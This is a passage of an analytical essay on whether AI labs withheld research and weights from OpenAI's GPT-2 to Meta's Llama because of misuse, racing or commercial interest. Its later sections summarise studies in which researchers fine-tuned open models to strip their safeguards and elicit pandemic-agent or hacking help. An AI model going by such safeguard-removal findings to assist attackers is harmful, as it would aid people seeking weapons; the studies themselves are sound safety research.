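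The word "unscrupulous" suggests misuse, but Sutskever was still talking about Dr. Amoral, and the harm he described would come from the unsafe AI itself, whatever its builder wanted. In March, when a fact checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, his colleague Greg Brockman drafted a vaguer answer. Brockman wrote that it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology", and that many AI agents of similar ability could keep "any one bad actor in check". His answer gave no sign that the founders had been discussing a hard takeoff.

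Other readers drew different points from Alexander's essay. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, described the objection as a worry about telling "people with bad or careless intention" how to build dangerous AI, a phrase that covers both Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral. The post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* focused on the race, arguing that OpenAI's published results made it easier for new rivals to Google's lab DeepMind to appear, some of them perhaps less committed to safety.

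The email was about acceleration, but it reached the public eight years later as evidence about whether OpenAI had kept its promises. Musk had sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its founding agreement, and OpenAI (2024) replied with a post that quoted Sutskever on becoming less open. The main text of the post left out his sentence about a hard takeoff and his remark about recruitment. Journalists found the recruitment remark in the full email, and TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness had been "mostly a recruiting tactic".

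Alexander has since changed his view of open weights. In 2026 he explained on Astral Codex Ten that he and other early critics "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who obtained one could become a frontier lab. Because frontier models now take enormous computing power to train, he thinks someone who downloads one can't become a frontier lab that way. Sutskever had already described the danger in his email as dependent on hardware.

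Alexander now finds misuse the more troubling risk of open weights. He still wouldn't put political effort into banning them in advance, because he expects governments to act after the first serious AI-assisted attack. He thinks people have to prepare for the danger of a superintelligent AI beforehand, because it would try not to give them a warning like that. His 2015 argument now applies, if at all, to published research, since a well-funded lab can build on a new training method much as Dr. Amoral would have used the plans.

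### GPT-3's interface and its "dull" paper

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it seems to have acted on both fears but explained only one in public. It offered the model through an application programming interface (API), which let customers send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and get text back without receiving the model's weights.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over an open release. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so large that few firms could run them, so hosting them would bring the technology to smaller businesses. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns, whereas it could never recall a model that people had downloaded. The announcement did not mention acceleration, and OpenAI's aim of reaching smaller businesses meant spreading the technology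 faster.

The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) and Wired's *OpenAI's Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020) both contrasted the sale with the previous year's warnings about GPT-2. Wired summarized the new pitch as "Pay us to put it to work in your business."

A company that sells access to a model can also police its use, so the contrast is less damning than it sounds. In *Structured access* (2022), Shevlane named this approach and wrote that the developer must restrict what people do with the system and stop them from modifying it to get round the restrictions. There is some evidence that this helps. Looking back after two years, OpenAI wrote that misuse of the API "often comes in different forms than we feared most", a reason to want rules that can change. In a 2024 submission to the US government, OpenAI described working with Microsoft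 to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. With open weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI could not have seen them.

None of this slows down a rival lab. To do that, OpenAI would have had to hold back the research paper, and for a while it did. A staff member told Shevlane that GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out" and that the delay was "one of the things we could do for AGI stuff". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the broad abilities of a human. The staff member did not explain further, but Shevlane inferred a worry common among people concerned about AGI, that developers will build it before anyone knows how to make it safe. The delay lasted months, which the staff member conceded "doesn't really count". It was also nerve-racking, because another lab might have published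 first.

OpenAI also tried to make the paper boring. The same person described it as "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis. It didn't prominently feature samples of GPT-3's writing, and OpenAI didn't publish a blog post about it.

OpenAI also delayed its papers on scaling laws, which describe how much a language model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. Another staff member told Shevlane that the lab had weighed the benefit of making the science more rigorous against the risk of encouraging governments and others to buy more computing power and "accelerating racing". He said such arguments were hard to settle in the abstract, and mentioned that the authors had a career interest in publishing.

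These interviews are the best evidence that OpenAI acted on a fear of acceleration before GPT-4, but they also show that the fear had little effect. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and the next month launched an API that let outsiders try the model. Shevlane calls it a "great irony" that GPT-3 became one of the most hyped AI systems ever, and thinks the API is the obvious explanation. Several Chinese groups later built similar models.

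Connor Leahy, who had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, was furious about the GPT-3 paper. He told Shevlane that researchers had widely considered scaling "a very silly thing to do" before GPT-3, which had usefully slowed progress, and that OpenAI "just torched all of that". He overstated how far OpenAI was alone in scaling, since Nvidia had trained a much larger model than GPT-2 in 2019. But his complaint was about the paper, so no restriction on the API could have addressed it. When OpenAI retold the history of GPT-3 in its 2024 submission, it mentioned revenue and misuse but left out the delayed paper.

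### One sentence about GPT-4

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and disclosed almost nothing about how it made the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* omits the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, training data and training method, "given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

"Competitive landscape" could refer to rivals who might copy a product, or to a race that makes every lab careless. Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, made clear that week that he meant rivals. In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, published in The Verge, Vincent quotes him as saying that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build and that "many many companies" wanted to do the same. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe...'*, reported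 for Fortune that the secrecy was mainly meant to stop commercial rivals from quickly replicating GPT-4.

Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected that to change, because at some point it would be quite easy, "if one wanted", to do great harm with such models. Harm that someone wants to do is misuse, so in the sentence about GPT-4, safety meant misuse, mostly by users of later models, and competition meant commercial advantage. Sutskever had understood the argument about Dr. Amoral in 2016, but he did not give it in either interview as a reason for keeping GPT-4's details secret.

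The details OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 don't fit its stated safety reason very well. A rival lab would have learned a lot from the number of parameters, but a fraudster has no use for it. Secrecy about methods protects a company's lead and also slows other developers down, so we can't tell from the omissions alone whether OpenAI cared about its profits, the pace of AI or both.

One thing OpenAI chose to publish suggests that it was concerned about profits. The report's longest technical discussion is about how predictably GPT-4's performance followed from its scale. OpenAI had trained small models and fitted a curve to their results, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computing power used in training, L is the model's final error at predicting text, and c is the error that no amount of computing power would remove. Using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power,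 OpenAI predicted GPT-4's error accurately soon after training began. It did not publish the values of a, b and c, but a hesitant investor in a rival lab would welcome the news that an expensive training run can have a predictable result.

Sutskever also said of OpenAI's early openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He expected it to be obvious to everyone within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise. In 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI was one of more than a hundred companies that publicly supported open-weights AI.

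### What OpenAI's forecasters said

OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card*, a long account of the model's risks, along with the technical report. One concern "of particular importance to OpenAI", according to its "Acceleration" section, is that racing between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. A footnote connects this concern to the company's Charter, in which OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

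OpenAI asked the forecasters it had recruited how changing the timing of the launch, the publicity or the way it sold the model would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They thought that waiting another six months would help reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received. OpenAI cautioned, based on recent launches, that keeping quiet achieves less when a model has new abilities that people can easily try. It did not name the launches, but ChatGPT, released the previous November with what Fortune called unexpected viral success, fits the description.

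OpenAI's separate analysis of international effects pointed to demand for competing products and also listed other things that can speed up AI, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, unwritten know-how that scientists share, and existing export control agreements.

OpenAI wrote that acceleration was "one of the reasons" it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. The forecasters' six-month delay would have been in addition to this, and OpenAI did not report adding it. It also did not publish the indicators or say how large an effect the forecasters expected, so outsiders can't judge how much the extra delay would have reduced acceleration. The publicity was not especially quiet either, since OpenAI's researchers gave Fortune interviews and a demonstration.

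Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn that the company used the six months before launch to make GPT-4 both safer and easier to use, as a developer might do for any important product. The system card shows that OpenAI took acceleration seriously enough to study it, but gives little sign that the study changed the launch.

The public argument that week was mostly about secrecy. Only one of the critics Vincent quoted brought up the pace of progress. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, worried about AI capabilities "advancing faster than we can adapt to them as a society".

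### Anthropic's unpublished research

Six days before the GPT-4 launch, Anthropic had cited acceleration as its reason for keeping most of its capabilities research private. It wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

This reason would hold even if every reader of the research were well-meaning. It also concerns methods and findings, because other developers can use them. Anthropic's founders knew how influential such findings could be. According to the same essay, several of them had developed the scaling laws in 2019 and their team had led the work on GPT-3, so they had helped to produce the papers that Leahy thought dangerous.

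Withholding research also protects a company's products, so the policy alone doesn't prove the motive. Anthropic's handling of its first model is better evidence. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company was wary of demonstrating frontier abilities even without publishing how they worked, and began to release Claude once the model was less far ahead of the public state of the art. Commercial secrecy doesn't explain why a company would keep a finished product off the market, but fear of acceleration does, because a release is most likely to spur rivals when it is ahead of anything they have seen.

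Some readers doubted that the restraint went far enough. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the essay, one commenter recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front of the field but not at the very front, to avoid accelerating the race. But the commenter said Claude seemed to have been ahead of other public models when it came out, and feared that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up AI by racing each other. The researcher Andy Matuschak objected in his note *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety* that the company had said nothing about incentives. He wrote that its founders, funders and staff would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that a claim that they would resist needed much more justification.

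Anthropic had partly anticipated this objection in the essay, arguing that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and that some safety methods work only on large models, so careful labs can't do the research they exist to do if they stay far behind the frontier. It called this a "difficult trade-off" and said it must avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. For these reasons, a lab that fears acceleration might build frontier models anyway. But this doesn't resolve Matuschak's objection, because a company with strong commercial incentives could use the same argument to justify almost any release.

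By 2026, Anthropic's most visible restrictions were aimed at preventing misuse. One was Project Glasswing, a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview that gave defenders a head start on attackers. Rivals could not use the model, but they learned that its abilities were possible. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would be careful about this sort of demonstration.

Another of its models, Claude Fable, had such strict limits on biology questions that Alexander took them as a measure of how much the company feared bioterrorism. He noted that a later version refused a little more gracefully. These limits restrain people who want to build weapons, but not AI developers. A limit aimed at acceleration would have to cover help with AI research, and would mostly inconvenience people doing ordinary scientific work.

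### Is "safety" a cover for commercial secrecy?

Many critics of the GPT-4 launch suspected that safety was an excuse. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI joked that people could "call it shut on 'Open' AI". He also told Vincent that nobody can tell where a model will fail without knowing what went into it. As an example, he said he wouldn't trust a self-driving car trained only where it never snows. William Falcon, who created the programming tool PyTorch Lightning, said OpenAI had every right to keep business secrets but was setting a bad precedent, because outside researchers could not suggest fixes. Both men were talking about accidents and errors, which secrecy can make worse even if it prevents some misuse.

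Others suspected that OpenAI kept its training data secret for legal reasons. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, some of it probably copyrighted, and artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing makers of image generators. When The Verge asked Sutskever whether this was the reason, he replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data included no pirated material.

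The accusation that safety was a cover story is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because the company named its commercial interest both times. It listed revenue first among its reasons for the GPT-3 API, and in 2023 Sutskever explicitly ranked competition above safety as a reason for withholding information. He also granted that there was "merit" in the critics' view that having more people study the models would help make them safer, and The Verge noted that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for this purpose.

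The accusation is stronger against the wording of the technical report, in which OpenAI cites competition and safety together without saying how much each mattered or which details each reason covered. A reader could easily think that publishing the number of parameters would have been dangerous. If safety had been the only reason, OpenAI could have shown the details to outsiders who were neither competitors nor likely to misuse them. It did say it planned to give more information to other third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh "the competitive and safety considerations" against the scientific value of openness.

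Whittlestone thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding the details, but she also saw a danger in the concentration of power over AI. She believed companies should not make these decisions alone. She proposed agreed rules on what to release and a larger role for independent third parties in judging the risks.

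## Were the two sides of the Llama debate arguing about the same danger?

In February 2023, Meta announced a large language model called LLaMA and offered the weights only to researchers it approved. Within days, someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, without Meta's permission. Copies were circulating in March while critics complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about GPT-4. Meta later chose to release LLaMA's successors to the public, and Llama, as the company later spelled it, became the main example in arguments about open weights.

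Both sides mostly talked about misuse. They more often misunderstood each other about timing, because critics worried about future models while defenders pointed to existing ones. Few people accused Meta of speeding up frontier AI development. When the pace of AI came up, it was usually because a defender of open weights was praising fast progress.

### The leak and the senators' letter

In a 2023 letter, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a subcommittee on privacy and technology, asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA. They feared spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. Hawley's office announced the letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) as a warning of "misuse".

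The senators gave the example of a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and begging for money, which ChatGPT refused to write and LLaMA wrote. This is weak evidence of marginal risk, because a swindler can write such a note unaided, though perhaps not thousands of them. The senators also acknowledged that people had used ChatGPT, a closed system, for phishing, malware and fraud. Their stronger argument was that OpenAI could change its model once it discovered abuse, whereas LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors".

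Nothing in their letter to Zuckerberg supported fears of acceleration. None of its nine questions was about rival developers or the next generation of AI. On innovation, they agreed with Meta's supporters. They wrote that open-source AI could help keep a few companies from dominating the field, and that concentrating expertise risked "stifling innovation and market competition".

VentureBeat reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to the open-source AI community. Zuckerberg declined to comment, but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. These responses addressed the downsides of restricting open models, which the senators had already acknowledged, more than the fraud the senators were asking about.

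Meta released Llama 2 openly that July. LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, later said that the company's leaders had debated the decision every week. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he and Meta's chief technology officer argued vehemently for release until Zuckerberg agreed. In *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, Robison (2023) highlighted licence terms that shut out competitors. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use the model. That clause would not stop a fraudster and affects only a few giant firms, so it fits a commercial motive better than a fear of misuse or acceleration.

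### The protest against "irreversible proliferation"

On 29 September 2023, protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco to demand that it stop releasing weights. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) had called on Meta to act before it released more advanced models with more dangerous capabilities. Elmore considered Meta's models "fundamentally unsafe" because anyone could remove the safety measures from downloaded weights.

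The harms in the protesters' press release were almost all forms of misuse. According to insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), the protesters cited research on phishing, cyberattacks and dangerous chemicals and pathogens. Peter Park, an AI safety researcher at MIT, predicted that Llama 2 and its successors would make fraud and propaganda easier. The protesters also worried about AI agents that act without human supervision, which is closer to loss of control. Their main complaint, that nobody can recall released weights, applies particularly to misuse. It is a weaker reason to single out open weights when the concern is acceleration, because OpenAI could not have withdrawn the news of GPT-4's abilities either.

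Elmore was also campaigning openly for a pause in AI development. The discussion under Elmore's post suggests that the protest's supporters knew they had different aims, and that misuse was not just a respectable argument for slowing AI down. One person planned to attend despite being "vaguely against trying to stop AI development right now", because they thought open models would eventually help terrorists. Another replied that opposition to open-sourcing frontier AI could attract "a broader coalition". A third wanted developers to meet safety requirements like those for nuclear power plants, both for the direct benefits and because meeting them "literally just buys us some time".

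Others thought the message was confused. One commenter complained that "unsafe" referred both to what people could do with current models and to what much more capable models might do later. This commenter expected the existing Llama models to do more good than harm, and feared that false alarms about them would discredit later warnings about human extinction. The commenter suggested that protesters instead target Meta's policy of releasing weights.

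Another commenter defended Meta against the charge of racing to build AGI, a charge the protesters had not made. The commenter wrote that three of the four major AI companies were trying to build "God-level AGI as-fast-as-possible", while Meta was behind and not moving at breakneck speed, so it did not yet deserve to be a target. This is a good reason for someone who fears acceleration to protest elsewhere. But it doesn't answer the complaint about proliferation, because a criminal can misuse downloaded weights whether or not the company that made them is ahead.

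### LeCun's replies

The best-known defender of Meta's policy was Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning. One of his most widely reported replies came in October 2023, after the physicist Max Tegmark accused him of offering acronyms instead of arguments. Tegmark's post, which DailyAI reproduced, thanked political leaders for taking arguments about existential risk seriously and did not mention open weights.

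LeCun answered that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic "are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment", as Futurism reported. He feared that scientists' warnings would help these companies get open AI research regulated. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he said the real catastrophe would be a few companies taking control of AI. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) reported that he complained "doomsday scenarios" were helping people who wanted to ban open-source research.

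LeCun's reply missed much of Tegmark's concern. Tegmark had helped organise an open letter that March asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Such a pause would apply to a lab whether or not it published its weights. LeCun said he had argued elsewhere against the doomsday scenarios, which he called preposterous, but his warning about corporate power has no bearing on whether a superintelligent AI would be safe. He was responding to a policy he expected others to base on Tegmark's fear.

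LeCun addressed misuse more directly in January 2024, when TIME asked him about powerful tools falling into the wrong hands. He cited a new report from the research organisation RAND, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). In it, Mouton, Lucas and Guest compared teams that planned a hypothetical biological attack using both the internet and a language model with teams that used only the internet. They found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. LeCun said this showed that the models did not make such planning easier, a somewhat stronger claim than the result supports. But his reply was about marginal risk, so it answered the question about misuse.

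He then conceded that future systems were "a different story" and gave another argument for openness. Society could try to hide the technology from bad people, or open AI up so that "progress is as fast as possible" and the bad people always trail behind. He preferred the second, in which "it's my good AI against your bad AI".

Someone who fears acceleration would see LeCun's protection against misuse as the danger itself. It also has a weakness as an answer to misuse, because openness gives defenders no head start. If a developer publishes its best model, attackers can download it on the same day as defenders. Defenders can still come out ahead through greater numbers, more computing power or better cooperation. The interviewer pointed out that police and armies normally have a monopoly on force, which good AI would lack if everyone had powerful models. LeCun replied that many Americans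 already have access to powerful weapons.

Elmore had attacked this view before the protest, rejecting a "Wild West where my good AI fights your bad AI". She and LeCun therefore understood each other quite well but disagreed about whether defenders would win.

LeCun also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that people are "fundamentally good", which recalls Altman's 2015 reply to the question about Dr. Evil. That argument does little to address concerns about misuse by a small minority. In 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun compared attempts to restrict AI with attempts to resist the printing press. French Tech Journal quoted his view that language models spread knowledge rather than generate it. The printing press comparison fits a model that repeats what is already on the web better than it fits GLM-5.3, which can build working cyber exploits.

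### Two public defences of openness

More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, released at the end of October 2023. They included LeCun, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Aaron Gokaslan, who had published a copy of GPT-2 four years earlier. The signatories accepted that open models could be "abused by malicious actors or deployed by ill-equipped developers", but argued that the same was true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer.

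The first half of this answer is incomplete, because one kind of model can be more vulnerable to abuse than the other even if both can be abused. The second half is about finding faults, which helps most with accidents and with attacks that exploit flaws a developer can still fix.

The signatories replied to the fear of misuse but not to the fear of acceleration. When they wrote that the debate about openness "should speed us up", they meant "a race to AI safety", not the acceleration that others feared. They wanted independent researchers to understand the risks sooner. They also wanted to make it easier for new companies to enter the field, but didn't discuss whether more competitors might make AI development more rushed.

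Zuckerberg published his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 was released. TIME noted that efforts to regulate AI were intensifying at the time and that advocates of open source were resisting them. Zuckerberg divided harm into unintentional and intentional. His examples of unintentional harm ranged from bad medical advice to an AI that copies itself or pursues a goal to humanity's detriment. He argued that open models would be less prone to unintentional harm because more people could examine them.

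For intentional harm, Zuckerberg wanted to compare a model with what people could quickly find through a search engine. He also expected larger institutions with more computing power to use AI to keep small-scale wrongdoers in check. This explains, as LeCun's argument did not, why defenders might win even when attackers have the same models. He treated states with vast resources as a separate case, and discussed China there.

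Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, pointed out that Zuckerberg could have argued, more modestly, that open models add a little risk but that their benefits outweigh it. Instead he claimed that they are safer than closed ones, by analogy with open-source software, where many programmers look for bugs and fix them. Nobel and colleagues thought the analogy only partly worked. Meta had not published Llama's training data, so outsiders could notice a fault without being able to trace its cause. A determined user could also remove the safeguards for less than $200.

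Neither of Zuckerberg's types of harm covers acceleration well. If releasing a model leads a competitor to rush out a dangerous system, the damage may be unintentional, but letting people inspect the first model won't prevent it. Zuckerberg did hope that open source would help AI speed up economic growth and research in medicine and science, but he presented this as a benefit, and it is mostly about diffusion.

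CSET's survey of the debate also had no category for acceleration. It sorted people by five priorities, including innovation, national security and safety. It counted faster AI research as a benefit of open models, and its list of their main risks mentioned faster research only where adversaries might use the models to keep pace with the United States. In favour of openness, it quoted Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, who warned that licences for large models would "dramatically slow down innovation". Some people who fear acceleration would support licences for that reason.

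### EleutherAI's earlier argument

EleutherAI had discussed both fears in 2021, before Llama existed, in a blog post defending its plan to release a model like GPT-3. It began with safety research, and argued that the first AI to transform society might be an enlarged version of existing language models. GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, so models of that size seemed safe enough to study, and researchers without much money needed access to them before anyone built dangerous ones. EleutherAI said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters if someone offered it one, because nobody could know what such a system might do.

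This addresses the fear of acceleration, because it proposes a good use for the remaining time. The post did not estimate how much the release might shorten that time.

The post then moved from one fear to the other within a single argument. It started with the damage done by the GPT-3 paper, which had shown well-funded organisations that they could build such models by spending more money. OpenAI had estimated that it was at best about six months ahead of anyone replicating its work. This much could apply to acceleration. But EleutherAI then guessed that the most dangerous 1 percent of actors would cause more than 99 percent of the damage, and concluded that trying to keep the technology from "bad actors" was futile.

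That conclusion is only about misuse. It is plausible for a hostile government that can pay to train its own model, but a poor fraudster can't. EleutherAI could dismiss the fraudster only by guessing who causes the damage, and it gave no data for that guess. The conclusion also leaves open whether one more public model would encourage other labs to build larger ones. EleutherAI's final argument, that language models are a "Photoshop for text" and that society needs to defend itself against disinformation in general, is also about misuse.

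InfoQ (2021) reported that Connor Leahy, an EleutherAI co-founder, had written the post in response to "concerns about the misuse of its models". It left out the concern about future AI that opened the post. EleutherAI's account later changed. In a statement for a US Senate forum, Biderman recalled that the group's founders felt OpenAI had "stifled innovation" and research by not releasing GPT-3, whereas the 2021 post had described the spread of such capabilities as damage. Between the post and the statement, Black and colleagues answered the concerns about misuse and future AI separately in their paper on GPT-NeoX-20B, so it is much easier to see there which reply addresses which concern.

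### How marginal risk works as a test

Many of these disputes depended on how much harm open models add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to work this out. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks.

An analyst first specifies the threat, including who would carry it out and how. The analyst then estimates how much of this harm already happens without open models, and how well existing laws, technical filters and other defences limit it. The analyst looks for evidence of what open models add only after these steps, then judges how easily society could defend itself against the added harm and states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

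Fake sexual images of real people are one example. People could make them with editing software long before AI, and some laws and website rules already forbade them. Open image models made the work much easier because a user can fine-tune one with only a set of photographs, whereas a company that runs a closed model can block requests. Websites can remove the results, but they can't stop someone from making more on a private computer. Kapoor and colleagues judged this marginal risk considerable, but they considered the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws low at the time.

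They also found that earlier studies often skipped some of these steps. Two researchers might seem to disagree about a danger when one measured what a model could do and the other considered how well society could defend itself.

The framework does not cover acceleration. Kapoor and colleagues limited marginal risk to "intentional misuse", and they counted faster innovation among the benefits of open models. Adapting the steps to acceleration would mean estimating how soon the next dangerous system would arrive with and without a release. That would require working out how the whole industry would have developed otherwise, which is much harder to establish than what people can find with a search engine.

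The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, adopted a similar test after receiving 332 public comments. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a risk counted as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It had to be greater for models with open weights than for comparable closed models.
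- It had to be greater for large foundation models than for smaller models or other technology, such as search engines.
- It had to come from future open models, over and above those that people could already download.

The last condition makes sense for a government deciding what to restrict, since it can't recall models that have already been released. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

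Most of the acceleration described so far would fail the first condition. The worries about GPT-4's launch and the GPT-3 paper, for example, did not depend on anyone downloading weights. If a closed launch excites rivals as much as an open one, that effect does not count under NTIA's test. Excluding it is reasonable in a report about open weights, but it means that a finding of low marginal risk is little evidence about whether AI is moving too fast.

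Two passages in the report do go beyond misuse. NTIA warned that some developers might build on open weights without good safety practice, "resulting in a race to the bottom". It also thought American weights could help rival countries and increase competition over military AI, which is mainly a worry about those countries catching up. NTIA does not say in either passage how to measure such an effect.

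NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. Its *FACT SHEET* (2024) recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions. NTIA wanted the government to track how long open models took to match the abilities of leading closed ones. It also admitted that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after a model's release.

### Experiments on misuse

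In 2023, Gopal and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on Llama and biological weapons, reported in *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?* They gave 17 participants up to three hours to find out how someone could obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic. Each participant put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, one with Meta's safeguards and one that the researchers had fine-tuned to remove them.

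The version with safeguards usually refused to help. The modified version gave some participants nearly all the key information the researchers were looking for. Gopal and colleagues concluded that if developers released the weights of more capable future models, safeguards would not stop people from using those models to acquire pandemic agents.

The experiment showed convincingly that people could remove Llama's safeguards, but it showed much less about marginal risk because no group attempted the task with only ordinary internet access. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn argued that without such a comparison nobody could tell whether the model had helped. The RAND study that LeCun cited did have a comparison group, but it tested the models of its time, whereas Gopal and colleagues were warning about later ones. Neither study included laboratory work, so neither shows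 whether a user could have produced a weapon.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, it tried to estimate how dangerous others could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. The researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, rather than testing it as users would receive it. They gave it web browsing for the biology tasks and trained it on competition-style hacking challenges for the cybersecurity tasks.

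Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was slightly better than other open models at some of the biology tasks but did not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release it.

Comparing gpt-oss with other open models is more useful for judging marginal risk. OpenAI can monitor o3 users and close their accounts, so an attacker might still gain from a weaker model that nobody supervises. For acceleration, the comparison with closed models is more relevant, since rivals will learn less from a model already behind the frontier. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reported that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind closed models such as GPT-5, which was released two days later.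 That gap could therefore reassure people worried about either misuse or acceleration, but OpenAI had tested only for misuse.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, several of them at EleutherAI, tested whether developers could make open weights safer by never teaching the model dangerous material. The researchers filtered texts about dangerous biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens, or fragments of text, about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

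A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering also does nothing to address fears of acceleration, because an AI lab can learn just as much from a model that knows no dangerous biology.

Until 2025, people could fairly argue that the evidence of harm was thin. In August of that year, AI Frontiers wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. A month earlier, in *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) had warned that an absence of catastrophes was not evidence of safety, since society might discover only after a model's release that it was dangerous. The 2026 findings on GLM-5.3 have strengthened their case on cyberattacks, where open models now appear to add considerable risk. But all of these experiments measured what a user could do with a model, not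 whether its release led another developer to build a better one sooner.

### Meta's retreat and partial return

In January 2024 Zuckerberg said that Meta wanted to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly". According to GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*, the company expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips by the end of that year. In December, a Meta vice president told a conference that it was "ridiculous" to imagine a world "where we enclose AI" (Hays, 2024).

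Meta had begun to set conditions on releasing its models by February 2025, when it published its Frontier AI Framework and said it would not release a model that it rated high-risk for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons. These are fears of misuse, specific enough for outsiders to test. But Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta then released its most advanced open models without publicly assessing them against the framework, which did not require it to publish such assessments.

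Zuckerberg gave a vaguer reason that July, in an essay about superintelligence, or AI that would surpass human abilities. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he now thought Meta might have to limit its open releases because of the risks. He referred to "novel safety concerns" but didn't explain whether he meant attacks by users, loss of control or something else.

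He almost certainly did not mean acceleration, because the essay was about Meta's plans to build superintelligence, and the company was spending heavily on them. Commercial reasons are harder to rule out. Meta had delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that the company's engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. If so, the model's poor performance explains the delay better than concern about its dangers.

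In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without letting people download the weights. The blogger Bender (2026), in *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto*, contrasted this with Zuckerberg's claim two years earlier that Meta's business did not depend on keeping models closed. When LeCun explained why he had left Meta, he said that the company had drawn its research lab into the short-term work of its product teams and that there was talk of restricting what researchers published. Someone who feared acceleration might welcome such restrictions because they would keep methods from other labs, but LeCun did not attribute the idea to any concern about safety.

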